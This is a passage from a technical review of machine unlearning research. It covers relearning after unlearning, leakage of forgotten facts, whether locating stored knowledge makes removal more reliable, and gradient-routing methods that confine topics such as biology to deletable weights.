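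Relearning the target in 7 epochs is only modest evidence that the network still contained it. The distilled network needed only 17 epochs, and it is close to a never-taught baseline because it started from random weights and had never trained on the target. Recovering the target without any examples of it is much better evidence, because the other clauses shared no variables with the target and could not have taught it.

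Shared variables made this kind of recovery more common. When clauses shared variables, training on the other clauses restored the target in 83 percent of runs after gradient ascent and in every run after the task vector method. If language models behave the same way, unlearned knowledge that shares components with knowledge the developer kept could return during ordinary further training.

To test whether fine-tuning had disturbed a fragile edit at random or systematically reversed it, Kodama and colleagues compared how each neuron's weights changed during fine-tuning with how they had changed during unlearning. For target clauses after the task vector method, on average at least 97 percent of the fine-tuning change lay along the same line as the unlearning change, far more than random drift would produce. This percentage doesn't show whether the weights moved back or further away, but the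 return of the clause suggests that they moved back.

Distillation gave a different result because the new network had developed its own encoding of the other clauses. The distance of about 1 does not prove that the target clause was removed, since a network can store the same clause in different neurons. Better evidence is that training on the other clauses did not restore the target. But training on all the clauses, including the target, also failed to restore it within 60 epochs. The new encoding may have left little room for another clause, so slow relearning can reflect how hard something is to learn as well as how little of it remains.

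### Comparing features with a retrained model

In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers, using retraining as the standard. They removed 20 classes, a fifth of the data, from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labeled pictures. They use "feature" to mean a pattern of responses across many images, not an SAE direction. They extract these patterns from a model's activations and match them between separately trained models.

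Most of the methods did well on standard tests, but none produced features close to the retrained models' features on the forgotten images. Some kept nearly all the original features, while others changed them a lot without making them more like the retrained models' features.

Dolgova and colleagues proved why such differences matter even when two models give the same outputs. Let φ(x) be a model's features for image x, which its last layer turns into an output. If one trains only the last layer for one step on another image z, the output for x changes by

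−η g (φ(z) · φ(x))

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for z. Two models with the same outputs have the same g. But if one of them represents the two images as similar and the other does not, the same step changes their outputs for x by different amounts, and they no longer agree.

The researchers kept each model's features fixed and trained a new last layer. After training on half of the forgotten images, models whose features differed more from those of the retrained models also differed more from them in behaviour. On a new task, recognising flowers, the retrained models reached 90.3 percent accuracy, while a model unlearned with random labels reached only 75.5 percent because it had lost features that retraining would have preserved.

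To test whether the features caused these differences, Dolgova and colleagues edited them. For one unlearning method, SalUn, adding the missing features restored most of the lost accuracy on flowers and pet breeds, while adding random ones did not. When they also removed features that the retrained models lacked, relearning became more like that of the retrained models. Removing those features but adding random ones in place of the missing ones helped too, though less, so both the surplus and the missing features seem to matter.

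Matching a model retrained without the forget set can require features that the original model never had. In a theoretical example, a shortcut predicts the right label everywhere. A second signal is helpful in the retain set but misleading in the forget set, and the two effects cancel, so the original model learns only the shortcut. The retrained model relies on the second signal. This can happen however small the forget set is.

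An unlearned model can therefore differ from a retrained one without containing hidden knowledge. It may have kept something it should have lost, but it may also have lost something it should have kept, or never learned what retraining would have taught it. Some researchers avoid retraining by testing whether they can restore the old features. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classification this way and found that most changed the model's final decision but kept the underlying features.

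### Facts that can be worked out from other facts

A model can also give a forgotten answer by inferring it. Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Toulouse is in France, but the model still knows that Toulouse is in Occitanie and that Occitanie is in France. A model retrained without the direct statement could make the same inference, so the inference is acceptable under the retraining standard. The unlearning would still have failed if the developer wanted to keep the answer from users.

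*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests for such leaks with a benchmark of facts from Wikidata, a public database. The benchmark asks about each forgotten fact in direct questions, paraphrased questions, reversed questions (from the answer back to the subject), and questions that chain two or three facts. Unlearning uses only the direct questions. The unlearning score is 1 minus the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, so a higher score means less leakage. The last column shows how well the model answers questions about retained facts.

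| Model and method | Direct | Reworded | Reverse | Chains | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B, unedited | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
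| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

The leak is clearest with gradient ascent on Mistral, which almost eliminated correct answers to direct questions, but the model answered reverse questions slightly better than before. The model may store the two directions of a fact separately, or both may use the same stored fact and the edit blocked only one way of reaching it. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

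NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' own method, combines NPO with training that preserves up to ten closely related facts. It stopped nearly all the leaks through chains of facts, but a model may fail a chain question because it has lost one of the connecting facts. The test's retained facts don't show whether the connecting facts survived, because they are deliberately more than three steps away from the forgotten answer. Mistral's chain scores are also less impressive than they look, because the unedited model already scored 0.582.

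A score of 1.000 means that the model's answers shared no words with the right ones. A model that had never learned the facts would probably guess a few countries or professions correctly, so a perfect score may be a sign of the excessive suppression that Kaleem found.

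## Whether finding where knowledge is stored makes removal reliable

Gradient ascent could make a small network miss a logical clause while barely changing the weights that encoded it. An obvious remedy is to find the weights that hold the knowledge and change only those. PISCES works this way when it searches for neurons that write a concept, and so does CLUE when it sorts components before training them. The argument for localizing first has three premises:

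1. The knowledge sits in a limited set of weights.
2. Some method can find that set.
3. Changing that set removes the knowledge and spares the rest, and does so better than changing other weights.

When a localized edit fails, any of these could be false. Several researchers have therefore decided in advance where a model will store something, so that if an edit fails, it isn't because they looked in the wrong place.

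### Whether a fact has a place

Much of the debate began with causal tracing, a way of finding which layers carry a fact. The researcher first adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a prompt, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

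effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

For this prompt, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.46, their effect would be about 0.5.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Popular editing methods change layers 4 to 9, but for many facts, tracing found the largest effect elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. So even if each fact is stored in one place, that place varies between facts. Tracing also shows where the model carries information while it reads a prompt, which may not be where an editing method should change the weights.

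The evidence is better that some concepts are stored in specific places in the weights. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of "concept vectors" from the weights of two open models. Each vector encodes a concrete concept. Deleting these vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts, whereas existing unlearning methods hardly changed the vectors. But the collection includes only concepts for which the researchers had found a vector, so it doesn't show how many concepts have one. The neurons that Chang and colleagues found for memorized passages were much less specific, since removing them also damaged recall of other passages.

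### Whether a search can find it

Different search methods can point to different parts of a model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of method in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. One, which they call output tracing, selects the components that most affect the model's answer. It includes causal tracing and a faster approximation called attribution patching. The other looks for the layers that add a fact to the model's internal description of the subject, before later layers turn that fact into an answer.

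Guo and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer's activations to predict the sports of 1,567 athletes. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models. The researchers took the MLP blocks in these layers to be where the model looks up the fact. Both output-tracing methods tended to select later MLP blocks in Gemma 7B.

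Checking one search against another to settle such a disagreement is circular, because the result depends on which search is assumed to be correct. If causal tracing is assumed to be correct, attribution patching looks accurate in Gemma 7B and the search for lookup layers looks poor. If the lookup layers are assumed to be correct, the ranking reverses. Boglioni and colleagues point out that such a comparison measures only whether two methods agree, and both could be wrong in the same way.

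They avoid the problem by choosing the storage location before the model sees the data. Their testbed, LACUNA, contains a 1-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model from the OLMo family. They made it as follows:

1. Take 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divide them into six groups.
2. Give each group its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. The eligible weights exclude the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers of the network.
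3. Continue the model's training on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text can change every weight, but text about a person can change only the weights of that person's group.
4. Assign three groups to the forget set and three to the retain set, keeping only people whose details the model has memorized.

Training therefore added the forget set's details to the model by updating a known 15 percent of the eligible weights, scattered through nearly all its layers. It added the retain set's details by updating a different 15 percent.

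Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the forgotten answers less likely. They chose it because it had ranked first among eight methods in *OpenUnlearning* (2025), although that comparison also warns about the limits of its ranking. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original self. Leaving out a constant margin, it multiplies the gradient for each answer by

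w = 2p^β / (1 + p^β)

where p is the typical (geometric mean) probability of the answer's tokens. With β = 10, the value used in LACUNA, w is about 0.52 when p is 0.9 but only 0.002 when p is 0.5. SimNPO therefore nearly stops training on an answer once it has become fairly unlikely, whatever is left in the weights.

The other two methods choose where to edit. MemFlex, from *To Forget or Not?* (2024), calculates gradients for the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep. It trains only the parts of the model where the forget gradient is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from the retain gradient. AlphaEdit changes the output matrices of selected MLP blocks, here in layers 4 to 8, and limits the change to directions that should not affect preserved knowledge.

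For comparison, the researchers added an "oracle" method that is given the forget set's weights and can change only those. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

The localization score is the AUROC for distinguishing the forget set's weights from the others based on how unlearning changed them. The researchers tried several measures of change and used each method's best score. The table shows results for models that had to forget email addresses and keep another kind of detail.

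| Model and measure | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, localization score | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.915 |
| 1B, forgotten answers: tokens still correct | 63.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 1B, retained answers: tokens correct | 58.8% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1B, change in MMLU (points) | +0.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| 7B, localization score | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.911 |
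| 7B, forgotten answers: tokens still correct | 37.1% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| 7B, retained answers: tokens correct | 69.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7B, change in MMLU (points) | +0.2 | −1.5 | −28.8 | −1.5 |

All three existing methods scored at or close to chance. Scores for the other kinds of personal data were almost the same. SimNPO could therefore suppress most of the forgotten answers without concentrating its changes on the weights that had learned them.

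The oracle's score of 0.915 is high by construction, because the oracle can change only the target weights. Its score can still be below 1, because a target weight that didn't change counts as tied with an unchanged weight elsewhere. If all the other weights stayed exactly the same, this score would mean that at least 17 percent of the target weights did not change either.

The low scores of MemFlex and AlphaEdit are weak evidence of how well they would find naturally stored knowledge. Both choose whole parts of the network, but LACUNA's target weights are scattered at random, so every large part contains about the same share of them and even a perfect choice among layers or modules would give no advantage. Boglioni and colleagues also used layers recommended by earlier work for AlphaEdit instead of running causal tracing.

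### Whether editing there works better

Even if a search finds where a fact is stored, editing that place may work no better than editing another. Hase and colleagues tested this with ROME, a method that replaces one fact by changing the output matrix of a single MLP block. They edited one of nine layers to make GPT-J give a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They then compared each edit's success with the edited layer's tracing effect for the same fact.

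At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well when the effect was larger. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

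These numbers have a weakness. ROME's average success was above 96 percent in every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer, as unlearning does. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

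Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is good evidence that an editor can change the answer without knowing where the fact is stored. It is weaker evidence about removal, because overriding a fact from another layer may leave the original in place.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning many facts at once rather than replacing single facts. They used TOFU's fictitious authors with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In the first experiment, they used each of three methods for locating knowledge, including a version of MemFlex, to select 10 percent of the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream. They then applied NPO to only those vectors, or to a random 10 percent.

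The researchers scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention by how much of an answer the model had to be given before it could complete the rest. Random vectors scored higher than all three search methods: 0.529 against 0.491 to 0.525 in Llama, and 0.582 against 0.508 to 0.542 in OLMo. This may be because the searches failed to find the right vectors.

To rule this out, Lee and colleagues controlled the storage location:

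1. They trained all the weights of a model on the retain set.
2. They trained it on the forget set, changing only a random 10 percent of the neurons' output vectors.
3. They unlearned the forget set by changing either those same vectors or a different random 10 percent.

Knowing the right vectors gave no clear advantage. The researchers compared results for the right vectors and for others, using four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). With NPO in Llama, for example, the score was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the others.

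They then tried to restore the internal computation directly by training each MLP block to match its output in the model that had never seen the forget set. The wrong vectors could reproduce these outputs about as well as the right ones.

A two-neuron example shows how this can happen. Suppose a question activates two neurons with strengths of 2 and 1, and learning the fact added a vector d to the first neuron's output vector, which adds 2d to the block's output. An editor can subtract d from the first neuron's vector, which undoes the learning, or subtract 2d from the second neuron's vector, which cancels its effect. Both edits give the same output for this question. But if rewording the question changes the strengths to 2 and 0.5, the first edit still removes the whole contribution, while the second leaves 2d − d = d.

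Lee and colleagues did not test whether the model could relearn the forgotten facts, so their experiment doesn't show whether unlearning undid the original learning or cancelled it. Targeting the right vectors was also unlikely to reduce side effects in this experiment, because training on the retain set had already changed every weight. The vectors that later learned the forget set therefore also carried retained knowledge.

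*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also found that the place where a fact is stored is often not the best place to edit it. The researchers added synthetic facts to a model through known sets of parameters, and their search identified the right set with an AUROC of 0.981. But the storage location matched the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would give. Editing through LoRA was better for 35 of the 36, so, as in Hase and colleagues' work, one choice of edit was nearly always best regardless of where the fact was stored.

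Qian and colleagues therefore choose weights by what the planned update would do to them:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted harm) / size of unspecific changes

The predicted harm is the larger of the estimated damage to the retain set and to other protected behavior, or zero if neither is positive. The best weights depended on the unlearning objective, and equal-sized selections for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their members.

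On LACUNA, the full method, which can also revise its selection during training, had a higher average score than the baselines in all six comparisons using these two objectives. But it selects whole neuron output vectors, which each contain roughly the same share of LACUNA's target weights, so the gain is very unlikely to come from finding where the model stored the data. With a third objective, the results were mixed, and several fixed selections did better.

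In one test on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, causal tracing helped identify which MLP blocks to train but was misleading when comparing MLP blocks with attention layers. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) tried to make the model forget particular people by training different groups of layers. Only training the MLP blocks that ranked highest in causal tracing made the model forget a substantial amount about those people while retaining its other knowledge well. Training random or low-ranked blocks caused forgetting only when the other knowledge collapsed too. Attention layers also had a strong peak in causal tracing, but training them barely reduced what the model knew about the people.

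### Editing the layers that look facts up

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that some of the disagreement comes from what the search looks for. In one test, they made the models forget every basketball player's sport. They trained on prompts such as "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", then asked for the same fact in a multiple-choice question listing four sports. The components selected in the lookup, output-tracing and random versions had the same number of parameters.

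| What they trained | Basketball, original prompt | Other sports | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

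Training the components found by attribution patching stopped the models from ever giving the right sport in the original format, but they still usually chose it from a list. One would expect this if the edit had blocked only one way of expressing the fact. Training the lookup layers blocked the right answer in both formats.

But training the whole model did too. Guessing among four sports would be right 25 percent of the time. The scores of 11.0 and 19.6 percent are both below that, so the lower one isn't evidence that the model forgot more. The clear difference is between the lookup layers and output tracing. The random version is a poor control because it hardly changed the answers even in the original format.

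The case for editing the lookup layers is stronger when models had to learn a wrong sport for 16 or 64 individual athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in those layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in any other way, even those edited in full. However, this task required replacing facts, not just forgetting them.

Guo and colleagues also retrained these models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63 percent of the forgotten information after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. In the paper's appendix, training the whole model, all MLP blocks or random components gave results competitive with training the lookup layers, so targeting those layers improved little on not locating the knowledge at all.

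The researchers also used probes to look for the original sport inside the edited models. The probes found it least often after edits to the lookup layers. After edits based on output tracing, they almost always found it in the early layers. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since changing a late layer can't affect the activations of earlier ones, but the result does confirm that the output-tracing edits left the early computation of the fact largely intact.

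### Relearning when the location is known

LACUNA's oracle is a fairer test of the argument for localization than Lee and colleagues' experiment, because the retained people's details entered the model through different weights from the forgotten people's. To test whether forgotten details would return, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people whose details the models had memorized. The researchers then asked about each of the 100 people in the forget set 200 times and counted a leak if the right detail appeared at least once.

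For email addresses, MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked large parts of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked the least. This is the most informative result in favor of precise editing, because the oracle's construction does not guarantee that forgotten details will stay hidden.

The advantage didn't extend to every kind of data. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. In one comparison, both leaked the license numbers of the same people, which suggests that some details are hard to remove with either method. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model despite a localization score of 0.500, so a low score doesn't always mean that knowledge will return.

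The oracle's clearer advantage is that it has fewer side effects. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the kind of data, while the oracle changed it by less than 2. After SimNPO, the model still answered questions about retained people almost perfectly, so general damage probably doesn't explain why it leaked so little. Checking only the model's first choice can also hide side effects. When MemFlex was used to make the 7B model forget email addresses, the retained details were still the model's first choice, but their average probability was close to zero, compared with 99.9 percent for the oracle.

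LACUNA's attack was also fairly mild. It used the same procedure that had taught the models to answer questions, which trains only small corrections in the last two layers. Guo and colleagues' attack changed all the linear parts of the model and used some of the forgotten facts. LACUNA's test would have missed a detail that survived in the earlier layers in a form the last two could not use.

The studies ask different questions about localization, which is one reason their conclusions differ:

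| Study | What the researchers locate | How they know the location | What they compare it with | Relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | MLP layers | causal tracing | other layers | no |
| Lee and colleagues | output vectors of neurons | chosen before training | other vectors of the same number | no |
| Guo and colleagues | MLP layers that look facts up | analysis of the trained model | output tracing, random components, whole model | yes |
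| Boglioni and colleagues | individual weights | chosen before training | three existing methods | yes |

None of these studies combines a known storage location, a random set of weights of the same size and a relearning test. In LACUNA, the oracle is given the storage location, but it also differs from SimNPO in its objective and in how many weights it may change. Running the oracle's objective on a random 15 percent of the weights would show how much the location matters. If the random version leaked just as little and did no more damage, the benefit would come from making a smaller edit.

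Resistance to relearning may also depend on how an edit changes the model's activations, not only on which weights it changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that existing methods mainly change activations along their dominant directions, and that relearning easily reverses these changes. Changes along minor directions were harder to reverse. The paper's method uses the minor directions, and it reduced recovery on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. An edit to the right weights could therefore still be easy to reverse if it changed activations mainly along dominant directions.

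### How far this carries to ordinary training

LACUNA shows that an edit can work well even when the knowledge is scattered. The target weights were spread at random through nearly every layer, yet the oracle suppressed the answers to be forgotten and kept the ones to be retained. But the oracle was given a complete map of the target weights, and the retained people's details were stored elsewhere, whereas ordinary training provides neither the map nor this separation.

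The retained details matter most when they resemble the forgotten ones. Ordinary training on two people's phone numbers can change the same weights, and Chang and colleagues found that removing one address damaged others. LACUNA prevents this overlap between its groups. It also makes selection easier by always using different kinds of data for the forgotten and retained sets, such as email addresses for one and license numbers for the other. Boglioni and colleagues did this because some methods performed poorly when both sets contained the same kind.

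The map would also be hard to reconstruct. A classifier trained to detect unusual weight distributions left by the restricted training scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing. The researchers intended this, since an obvious pattern would have revealed where the knowledge was stored. Naturally stored facts may be easier to find because they follow the structure of the network, as the lookup layers suggest. They may also be spread more widely. Neither LACUNA model memorized enough when each group could change only 1 or 2 percent of the eligible weights, and both memorized more when all the weights could change.

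Hazardous knowledge is even less like the facts used in LACUNA. A phone number is an arbitrary string that hardly helps the model with anything else, whereas knowledge about a virus is connected to much of biology. LACUNA also adds its facts late in training, and facts added by fine-tuning can be harder to recover after unlearning than facts from the original training.

Lee and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether their result holds for models trained without restrictions. Their experiment and LACUNA show what an editor could do if it knew where knowledge was stored, but neither locates knowledge in an existing model. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories may not be very localized in ordinary models, and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start.

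## Training a model to keep a topic in one place

Anyone editing a finished model first has to find where it stored a topic. A developer who controls training can choose the location in advance by letting text about the topic change only a reserved set of weights, and can delete those weights afterwards. LACUNA uses this kind of masked training to build its test models, and other papers use it to remove knowledge.

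### Gradient routing

In each training step, the model makes its predictions in the forward pass, and the training program calculates the gradients it uses to change the weights in the backward pass. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text, so a text about viruses can change some weights but not others. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole model still contributes to every prediction.

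Their unlearning method, Expand, Route, Ablate, works as follows:

1. Before training, add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in forget-set texts, let the new neurons learn normally, but lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero.
3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

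The researchers first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They compared it with data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. When every forget-set story was labelled, the model trained on filtered data resisted relearning best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the topic than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 of the forgotten stories. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text.

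A test on a 700-million-parameter model gave a less clear result. The researchers chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", and routed them to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage wasn't specific to biology. Biology showed the larger increase only after they fine-tuned the model on web text and then retrained it on two of the biology texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

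### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing labelled text has an advantage over filtering it out, because of an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled text creates useful features in the reserved weights. Those features are also active on related unlabelled text, where they improve the model's predictions. The rest of the model then has less error to correct, so it learns less about the topic.

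Suppose that predicting a biology term requires a signal of 1, and the reserved weights already supply 0.9 after training on labelled texts. Training on unlabelled texts then adds only the missing 0.1. If the reserved weights and the rest of the model learn equally fast, each gains 0.05, so deleting the reserved weights leaves a signal of 0.05. A filtered model has no reserved weights, so training on enough unlabelled texts would teach it the whole signal.

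This explanation requires the reserved weights to be active on unlabelled text. They aren't in DEMix, an older design that has separate MLP blocks for different kinds of data and runs only one at a time. In the children's story test, an unlabelled forest story ran through the block for retained stories, so that block had to learn about forests by itself. Deleting the forest block then removed nothing unless every forest story had been labelled.

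Absorption can also extend to related words. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, but that entry also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, bases the case for routing on this effect, arguing that training puts no pressure on a model to store dangerous information twice. A commenter on the post called this the main crux.

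### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Reserved weights in the forward pass | Weights that the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the forget topic | on | reserved weights only |
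| Labelled as other topics | off | all other weights |
| Unlabelled | on | all weights |

In the second row, the model learns to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does little harm. The third row allows for absorption. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights by setting them to zero.

SGTM also applies its masks later, calculating all the gradients normally and then discarding the ones for weights that the training text must not change. The original method blocks the error signal as it passes back through the activations, which also changes the gradients of earlier layers. It still allows forget-set text to change the matrices that write a layer's results back into the residual stream.

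To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7 percent of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the remaining weights, whereas with filtering the model would have learned from all of it.

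Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. With the masks switched off, Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text did, as expected from absorption. In the rest of the model, the gradients from the two languages were similar in size, so size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters too.

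### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using labels from an automatic classifier that made mistakes. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For comparison, they also tried filtering the training data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

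The next table expresses each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 percent means that ordinary training on all of Wikipedia would reach the same loss with 38 percent less compute. A high penalty is good for biology and bad for the other topics.

| Method | Biology | Related topics | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
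| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, and it harmed related topics less than the strict filter did but more than the weak one. On general topics, it did 5 percent worse than the ordinary model according to one part of the paper and 6 percent worse according to another. The gap with the filtered models is larger, because they trained for just as long as the ordinary model, so they saw more text on general topics and ended up better at them.

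To test how easily the models could relearn biology, the researchers fine-tuned each one on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the weak filter, and 350 after either the strict filter or SGTM. The SGTM model may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly worse overall. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, at the same loss on general topics as the SGTM model, the SGTM model relearned biology about as fast as the weakly filtered one. It relearned faster at first, so Shilov and colleagues suggest that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

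SGTM's biggest drawback is that the model is weak at biology even before deletion. With the reserved weights still in place, it had a compute penalty of 85 percent on the topic. Much of SGTM's success therefore came from the model never learning biology well, rather than from deletion. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a model without biology, but it does to one who also wants a full version for trusted researchers. A looser setting, with more reserved neurons and fewer masks, cut the penalty before deletion to 30 percent. However, it also left more biology in the model after deletion than the stricter setting did, with a penalty of 88 percent.

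All these results measure loss on text. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP. They also expect that users could still supply the missing information in a prompt, as they can with models trained on filtered data.

### A controlled test of entanglement

SGTM also lets researchers test whether shared storage causes unlearning's side effects. Researchers had long suspected this, but they had compared different data or different unlearning methods, so other differences could have explained their results. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the data and methods the same and changed the model.

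The researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, with biology as the forget set. The models used SGTM for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps. Ordinary training always came first, because scattering the SGTM steps throughout would have let absorption separate the topics strongly even in the 20 percent model. The researchers did not delete the reserved weights or give the unlearning methods any information about them.

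They measured entanglement by taking 1,024 texts on each of two topics, averaging the model's last-layer activations over each text, and scaling every average to length one. Each topic then forms a cloud of points, and three measures compare the clouds:

- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between them.
- Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a much larger space and measures the squared distance between the two averages there.
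- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points would have to move along each line to turn one cloud into the other.

All three showed that biology moved away from the other topics as the share of SGTM steps rose, with the biggest change between 40 and 60 percent. SGTM treats general topics and topics close to biology alike, so the researchers compared these two groups as a control. They also separated, but only a quarter to a third as much. Absorption may explain this separation too, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain some unlabelled biology.

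The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model. RMU was one. The other two minimize these losses:

weighted gradient ascent (WGA): retain loss − λ × weighted forget loss

weight divergence regularization (WDR): retain loss − λ × distance from the original weights

WGA gives more weight to forget-set tokens that the model predicts confidently. WDR moves the weights as far as it can from their starting values while keeping the retain loss low, and it doesn't train on the forget set. The researchers tried four to six settings for each method, with five runs per setting.

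The retain cost is the rise in loss on general topics by the time the loss on biology has risen by 0.4. A rise of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token has fallen by about a third. The table shows how much lower the retain cost was in the most disentangled models than in the one trained without SGTM.

| Method | Retain cost | Cost on topics close to biology |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
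| WDR | about 1.3 times lower, with overlapping standard errors | slightly lower, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear order |

With WGA, the models fell into the same two groups as in the entanglement measurements, one with up to 40 percent SGTM and the other with 60 percent or more. The same was true with RMU, except that the 20 percent model did as well as the most disentangled ones. RMU's side effects were also about a hundred times smaller than WDR's, so a fourfold difference in them has little practical importance.

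This is the best evidence so far that sharing causes side effects, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed how the models were trained, which may have affected other properties, probably including how well the models learned biology in the first place. The SGTM settings came from the earlier Wikipedia experiment, where the model learned biology poorly, so a 0.4 rise in loss may not mean the same amount of forgetting in all six models. SGTM also concentrates a topic in fewer weights, which could make it easier to unlearn even if sharing played no part. The models are small, and the researchers didn't test whether the biology knowledge came back after unlearning.

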